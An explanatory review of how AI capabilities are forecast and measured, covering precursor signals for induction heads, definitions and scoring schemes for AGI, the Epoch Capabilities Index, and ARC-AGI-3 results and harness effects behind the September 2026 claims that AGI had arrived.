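Signs of some abilities may appear inside a model before those abilities affect its answers. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction heads, which copy repeated sequences with the help of an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, using the same settings but different random seeds, and treated the point when the earlier head began to form as a warning that an induction head would follow.

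The models learned to copy sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm typically came 975 steps earlier, a lead of roughly 15% of the training run. The order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the models acquired the ability. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps' notice. Howe then applied the forecasting rule to new runs without changing it, and it predicted the right interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

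A warning system also has to avoid false alarms. To check this, Howe built models that could not develop induction heads, for instance by removing all repetition from the training text, and the alarm did not go off in these models. He then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could never learn to copy. These false alarms disappeared when he also required an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour.

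Changing the training settings caused another failure. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability. A proportional rule worked better, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step number at which the alarm went off. This ratio held in five new runs at another learning rate, though Howe could not explain it.

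There is less evidence from larger models. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked how many dimensions a model's internal representations used. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, this number fell sharply and partly recovered about 49,000 steps before the model learned one difficult task. But the drop was about as deep in a model with 410 million parameters, which reached only 28% on the same task and then fell back to 4%. The depth of the drop therefore doesn't predict which model will succeed. On seven easier benchmarks, there was no advance signal.

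Howe says his method is not ready for the largest models. It covers one ability whose precursor was already known, and most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. A company that trains one very large model also lacks the comparable runs, including deliberate failures, needed to calibrate an alarm. And an alarm during training gives no information about a model before its training begins.

### What rules can rely on

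Average loss is the most predictable quantity if developers keep the same training method and choose its settings well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256. They still warned that small errors compound over long extrapolations.

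Average scores across many benchmarks are fairly predictable within a model family, and so are scores on many tasks at which smaller models sometimes succeed. But nobody can yet reliably predict whether or when a model will gain a particular ability that all earlier models lack. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add uncertainty because later training can change scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* points out.

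The difficulty of predicting abilities is a problem for safety rules that take effect at a certain level of ability. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies in which such thresholds trigger stronger security and limits on release. OpenAI's "High" threshold, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and its "Critical" threshold covers those that create a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". "Critical" abilities are probably the hardest to forecast, since developers may have no earlier successes to extrapolate from and no established test.

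Some laws use training compute instead, which developers know in advance. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But what models can do with a given amount of training compute keeps changing. Ruan and colleagues first set a limit of 8.4 × 10^22 operations for their weaker models, about a quarter of what the largest GPT-3 had used. They had to lower the limit because so many of these models were already nearly perfect at the arithmetic tasks.

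Rules about dangerous abilities therefore have to rely mainly on tests of existing models, including unfinished ones. If fine-tuning can predict an ability at most a factor of four in compute before it appears, and only a factor of two for some tasks, developers would need to test at least every time the compute doubles. They should also measure rare successes. A model that can break into a computer system once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test, but an attacker who can check each attempt automatically could run it 10,000 times.

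## Defining general intelligence and scoring models against it

Tests of single abilities can't show how close a model is to general intelligence until someone specifies which abilities count and how good a system has to be at them. The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) originally specified neither. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001. Since 2019 researchers have tried to make AGI measurable, but they have chosen quite different things to measure.

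### Speed of learning and breadth of performance

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying vast amounts of practice. If two systems learn to play a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, a test of skill would give them the same score. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is far more intelligent, provided it did not start with more relevant knowledge.

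Chollet's definition of intelligence gives no credit for what a system already knows, so his ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles. In the early versions, a system sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, counts the actions a system takes in an unfamiliar environment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this count shows how much experience the system needed. The count leaves out the huge amount of text a model saw in training, so it captures only part of Chollet's definition. Under that definition, a program with a doctor's knowledge would get no credit for it, however useful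 it was to patients.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) rates systems by what they can do, regardless of how they learned to do it. It separates generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, from performance, how well the system does those tasks compared with people.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled adult |
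| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. It classed the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI" because they could attempt a wide range of tasks but did most of them no better than an unskilled person. Most earlier uses of the term AGI correspond to the paper's "Competent" level, which no public system had then reached. The framework does not require physical skill. It also left open which tasks to use and how many a system must do well, so two people could place the same model at different levels.

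### The well-educated adult as the standard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It supplies a list of tasks based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks; Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop that theory.

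That theory comes from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different kinds of tests correlate. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another and, to a lesser extent, on tests of reasoning. Factor analysis, a statistical method, groups tests whose scores rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version of the theory with a general factor at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory to some extent.

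Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities into a list of ten abilities worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. They scored GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Ability | What it covers, for example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
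| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Keeping track of words, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling new names, stories and procedures days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, avoiding hallucinations | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
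| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm, speaking naturally | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues called this a "jagged" profile. At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from tasks with images or sound.

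People score a model by hand against a list of task descriptions, using whatever good tests exist at the time. Many points depend on a cut-off. A model earns both arithmetic points if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without simply having memorised the answers. The test for finding rules is Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the piece that completes a pattern. Full marks require a result at or above the 90th percentile of the human population, so about nine in ten people would miss some of these points. The standard is therefore higher than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes someone who has mastered every tested area, rather than anyone with a degree.

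Cut-offs also have the same effect as the all-or-nothing metrics in the dispute over emergent abilities. To earn the four points for avoiding hallucinations, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the web. A model that reduced its rate of false answers from 40% to 6% would still earn none of the points, and a small further improvement could then earn all of them. A sudden rise in the AGI score would therefore not by itself show that the model had improved suddenly.

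### Memory and "capability contortions"

To test long-term storage, an examiner presents something new in one session and asks about it in another, typically after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other activity. The tasks include recalling the plot of a 3,000-word story, using a made-up cipher, and listing 10 to 20 words from memory with at least 90% accuracy. The model may not use external tools such as web search. GPT-5 earned no points for linking new facts, remembering the gist of stories and events, or recalling exact wording. Hendrycks and colleagues considered this lack of long-term storage perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

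Retrieval concerns knowledge a model already has. Both models earned four of the six points for fluency, which covers tasks such as listing uses for a pencil within a minute. Neither earned any of the four points for accuracy, because both often hallucinated. One sample question is about the strategy that won Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

Many users would not notice these weaknesses, because developers work around them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and discuss two:

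- **Long context windows in place of long-term memory.** A user can put a whole codebase or weeks of notes into the prompt. The model then has the information, but it has learned nothing and needs the same text again next time. Processing so much text is expensive and can overload the model's attention, and the approach breaks down for work that builds on weeks of experience.
- **Web search in place of reliable recall.** Looking up facts reduces hallucinations without making the model's own knowledge more dependable. It also does not provide a lasting, updatable memory of private conversations and projects.

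They argue that anyone who mistakes these workarounds for general ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive. As a better solution to the memory problem, they suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights as it gains experience.

The argument is persuasive as a diagnosis, since a score that allowed every tool could not show what the model itself lacks. It is a weaker reason to deny credit, because people with poor memories can do demanding jobs if they keep good notes. The AGI score itself makes an exception by allowing search for questions about current affairs. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, and they take no position on how a machine's memory should work. They acknowledge that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching when the model has web access, so they would give the people in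 the comparison group the same tools. A model with an excellent system of saved notes might therefore do well under their framework and score zero under the other.

### How the total depends on the kind of average

Adding the ten marks is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of ten percentages, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth gets 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if the missing ability were long-term storage, such a system would suffer from "amnesia" despite its high total. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the score.

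*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes changing the average instead. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten percentages together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the overall score zero. The table uses GPT-5's published scores and varies only its score for storing long-term memories.

| Mark for storage (out of 10) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
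|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% |
| 10 | 67% | 61% |

The geometric mean reflects the idea that a complete lack of memory is crippling. But the first point for storage raises the mean by 49 percentage points and the other nine together raise it by only 12, so the result depends mostly on whether the examiner awards zero or one. Fourati avoids the zero by replacing it with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one thousandth instead would roughly double that figure for the same model.

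His main proposal combines a whole family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten percentages, each average has the form

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Negative values penalize weaknesses even more. Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. His starting total for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published figure. Under this measure, a system with nine perfect marks and one zero would score about 38% instead of 90%.

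As support, Fourati points out that GPT-5 versions scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities have no common scale, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

The measure also depends on which tests it includes. When Fourati applied it to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72%. The model's lowest score on any benchmark was 23%, and none of the benchmarks tested whether it could retain new information between sessions. Fourati cautions that such a score cannot measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

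Even GPT-5's zero depends on how psychologists classify mental abilities. In the 16-ability version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined them too, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on that ability. Across the resulting nine equally weighted abilities, the arithmetic mean of its scores would be 61%, and the geometric mean would be 54% instead of zero.

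### Whether tests made for people suit machines

A more basic objection is that psychologists validated these tests on people. A person who does well on Raven's matrices will probably do well on many other tests, so a short test can indicate a much wider range of abilities. The same inference can fail badly for a machine. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines of code that scored above the human average on some IQ tests but could do nothing else.

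Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the correlations found in people may not hold for AI systems, so they give reasoning no more weight than any other ability and treat Raven's matrices only as a measure of finding rules. They also recommend rewording questions, in case developers have trained a model on the test. A battery this broad is much harder to pass with a narrow trick, and Sanghi and Dowe's program would have scored almost nothing on it.

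These replies deal with the narrow program, but they do not show that the ten categories suit machines. The categories come from how people differ from one another, and models may differ in other ways. The weighted average that captured most of the differences between models in Ruan and colleagues' work resembles the general factor in human intelligence, which is some evidence of a similar pattern. But the benchmarks behind that average tested work with text, not vision, hearing or memory across sessions. Researchers also cannot calculate how long-term storage relates to the other abilities if every model scores zero on it.

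Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines. They criticise earlier efforts, including the AGI score, for incomplete coverage and weak comparisons with people. Their list of ten faculties includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. They would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then calculate the percentage of people a system outperforms on each faculty.

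This would be a firmer basis for calling a system "human-level" than a set of cut-offs, but so far it is only a plan. The paper's profiles describe three invented systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Their standard of beating the median on all ten faculties would also need careful interpretation. It is harder than matching an average person, because most people are below the median at something.

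### Weights and physical skill

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The choice of weights makes a large difference to the score. GPT-5 would score 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally. It would score 44% if long-term storage counted for 30% and the other nine shared the rest. Some of the smaller weights are also hard to defend, such as giving 1% to reacting quickly to a single signal, the same as planning.

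A related objection is that the AGI score leaves out touch and the control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded them because they wanted to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensory and motor skill half of the total, since its approach treats the body as central to human thought. A system with perfect marks for thinking and none for physical skill would score 50%.

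Excluding physical skills is reasonable for a measure of thinking, since a person who becomes paralysed does not lose general intelligence. But a system that scored 100% might still be unable to do a plumber's job. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

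### Different definitions, different verdicts

Aguilera Briones argues that Chollet's definition, the levels of AGI and the AGI score measure three different quantities, so better evidence about models would not make them agree. He examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under any of those three, or under an economic definition, which would have required evidence that the systems were replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, and no other researchers have repeated it. His argument that the definitions measure different things does not depend on his scores, since a model can answer many questions better than most adults and still remember nothing the next day.

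Nobody appears to have published AGI scores for the models of 2026. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relied on the original table. The 57% score therefore describes a system from 2025 and cannot settle the claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that those claims came without any definition or test.

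## 2024 to 2026: fast rises in test scores and the claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after a steep rise in some test scores, some people reacted to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by declaring that AGI had arrived. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the top score by a general-purpose model rose from about 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September under nearly the same conditions. Progress across many benchmarks combined has been faster since 2024 than before, but much steadier than the rise on ARC-AGI-3.

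### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark distinguishes between models only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its method, which Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), gives each model one number for its ability, C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a steepness a. It chooses these numbers so that the following formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

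score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula depends only on differences in ability, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula shows how steady progress can look sudden on one test. Suppose a is 0.3 and the best model's ability rises by 14 points a year. Its score is 1.5% one year before its ability matches the benchmark's difficulty and 98.5% one year after. Most of that rise, from 11% to 89%, happens in the middle 12 months.

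From 2023 to early 2025, the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year on the index. The best models overall have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Scaling laws for pretraining could not have predicted this speedup because they leave out reinforcement learning.

The average of 6 points a year combines a flat year with a fast one. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year apart, scored 126.2 and 126.5. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Reasoning models may therefore not account for all of the acceleration. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points in either direction, so the flat year could be partly due to measurement error.

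In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record about a week later. A rise of 14 points a year from o1-mini's 136.6 would have reached about 167 by November, so the record was roughly six months ahead of that trend. Two models above the trend are weak evidence of another acceleration, because the scores of recent leading models have been uncertain by about three points either way.

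### Why scale is no longer a single axis

The 2022 definition of an emergent ability compares smaller models with larger ones. That comparison works best within a family of models trained the same way, but the leading models of 2026 were trained in different ways. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same compute, for example through better data or training methods. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high.

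Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations achieves what would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations with the methods of two years earlier, which is equivalent to a 36-fold increase in compute. A single yearly rate is a simplification, because a new method may help large models more than small ones, or help with mathematics and not with writing. Compute and algorithms also depend on each other. Developers need compute to try out new methods, and Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

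When a new model can do something its predecessor could not, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was size, data, reinforcement learning or something else. Graphs of frontier models now usually plot progress against release date instead of compute. A jump on such a graph may well surprise people, but it does not test the original claim that abilities appear suddenly with scale.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

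ARC-AGI-3 is the latest test inspired by Chollet's definition of intelligence. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private", using them to test commercial models without publishing them, and reserves the last 55 for a competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels. The first serves as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

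The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people:

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes three times as many scores 11%. The tester stops the run at five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking and rereading don't lower the score. A model that beats the baseline can score up to 115% for a level, but no more than 100% for a whole game. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

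Under these rules, weak results score very close to zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one eight-level public game and scored 0.15%. That level is worth one thirty-sixth of the game's score, which implies that the model took about four times as many actions as the baseline.

ARC Prize made the human baseline less demanding in April 2026, when it switched from the second-best player on each level to the median. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one player's lucky choice could set an unreasonable standard under the old rule. The switch raised scores by only about half a percentage point. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* now defines the baseline as the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. When the number of players is even, the slower of the middle two sets the baseline.

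Each level's baseline excludes players who failed it, so a typical person scores well below 100%. When ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. In its published counts for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. Only two of 14 people finished the hardest of these games. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%. Some failures may reflect low effort, since unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of only 5.9 minutes and participants received most of their pay regardless of results.

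### From under 1% to 79%

The scores in the table come from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and lets it pass written notes from one move to the next.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
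| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The November figures come from two reviews by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The test conditions changed slightly when ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* introduced a revised default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. ARC Prize also tests each model only once, so small differences in score mean little.

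The rise looks like a single leap in the summer of 2026 partly because the scores are percentages. Another measure, suggested by the formula behind the Epoch index, is the points a model earned divided by the points it missed. That ratio was 0.0043 for GPT-5.5, 0.084 for Sol and 1.7 for Astra, so it grew about 20-fold each time. By this measure, the rise from 0.43% to 7.8% was about as large as the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. Each took less than three months, which is still extremely fast. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also recorded 30.2% between Sol and Astra, so the top score did not jump directly from 7.8% to 62.7%.

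Squaring could also exaggerate a rise. If a model completed every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline, it would score about 8%. Cutting that to 1.26 times would raise its score to 63%, so a threefold gain in efficiency would produce an eightfold gain in the score. However, this effect probably explains little of the actual rise. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models that could solve a game to take many more actions than people do. The scores therefore rose mainly because models completed levels that earlier ones had failed.

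A model gets no credit for a level until it completes it, much as a sum gets no credit under exact match until every digit is right. Earlier models had some of the skills the games required, but their scores barely reflected them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of games. In the game with the bucket, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan and scored 0%. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the old arcade game Breakout. In a third game, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then failed the second level because it kept to that theory.

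Scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were a poor guide to scores on their successor, ARC-AGI-3. Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower than Sol on ARC-AGI-2, at 90.4%, but almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3.

Training on similar games could also have contributed. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly used the tests' code for turning numbers into colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes simple memorisation less likely. But a developer could generate large numbers of practice games, and nobody could tell from a score how much of the improvement came from them.

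Composite measures differ on how big an advance Astra was. Epoch put it eight points above Sol, or about seven months of progress at the usual rate. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced. Astra improved at long knowledge-work tasks but got worse at several others, including scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. A model can therefore score much higher on one test without raising its average on others.

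### What the harness contributed

Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the difficulty to two features of the standard harness.

The harness kept Sol's past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but deleted its private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. A screen contains 4,096 cells, so about 40 screens were enough to reach that limit.

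OpenAI changed both features. The software kept the reasoning from earlier moves and, when the record grew too long, summarised it (OpenAI calls this "compaction") instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported no separate scores for the two changes, so their individual effects are unknown. It also tested its own model on games that anyone can study, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect with Astra.

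According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The remaining dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, the standard harness was not entirely neutral, and the July gap between Sol and Claude Opus 5 may overstate the difference between the models.

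In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games in both ways. Its "Provider Adapter" harness keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI had proposed. The table shows the results for each reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
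| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter, but more reasoning helped a great deal without it, probably because the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the game on every move. Astra also did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the standard harness preserves. ARC Prize did not test this explanation, and each figure comes from a single run.

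Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. On the standard harness, Astra beat Sol by 55 points. Astra's best score on the other harness was 37 points higher than its best on the standard one, which makes up the rest of the 92-point gap. The difference between the models was similar when both used retained reasoning and compaction. Astra scored 98.6% and Sol 38.3%, a gap of 60 points, although Sol's figure comes from the public games. The new model therefore accounts for roughly three-fifths of the 92-point gap, and the harness for most of the rest.

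ARC Prize had good reasons to be wary of harnesses when it launched the test. A harness from Duke University that let a model run Python code to search its own history raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that a harness designed around known games measures its designers' intelligence as well as the model's. Public games are especially easy to target, and ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

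The same caution applies to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, which used existing models with no further training. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. With the harness, Claude models scored 99% and Sol scored 95%. The team reran any game with a score below 80% using a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The results show that models available in July could infer the rules of these games when software made them follow this method, but not that they would have adopted the method themselves.

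The objection is much weaker for the Provider Adapter, which contains nothing specific to puzzles and uses features available to any developer. People also remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the standard harness gave the models a handicap that the human testers did not have. ARC Prize predicted in its paper that general improvements in harnesses would end up inside the products companies sell. The adapter result is more informative about what a complete system can do, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now reports both. Its *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, evidently with adapted harnesses, since their standard scores were much lower.

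### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra's release the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society, a research association, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades.

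OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It also scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, according to OpenAI. These results cover several of the proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. The evidence on Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, came from earlier GPT models. Other proposals would require a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house or a machine to do people's paid jobs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten varied tasks and would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

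AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but the model that Brockman and Huang were discussing does not deserve most of the credit.

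Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five results had changed, according to TNW. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. An advance draft gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, the result at the maximum reasoning setting, while the public page gave a slightly higher result from another setting. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points between runs. These changes do not affect the main comparison on ARC-AGI-3, but they are a reason not to read much into small leads.

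ARC Prize did not consider its result proof of AGI. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone. But its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it said they do not represent the complexity of the real world. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness. No model had come close to doing this perfectly by November.

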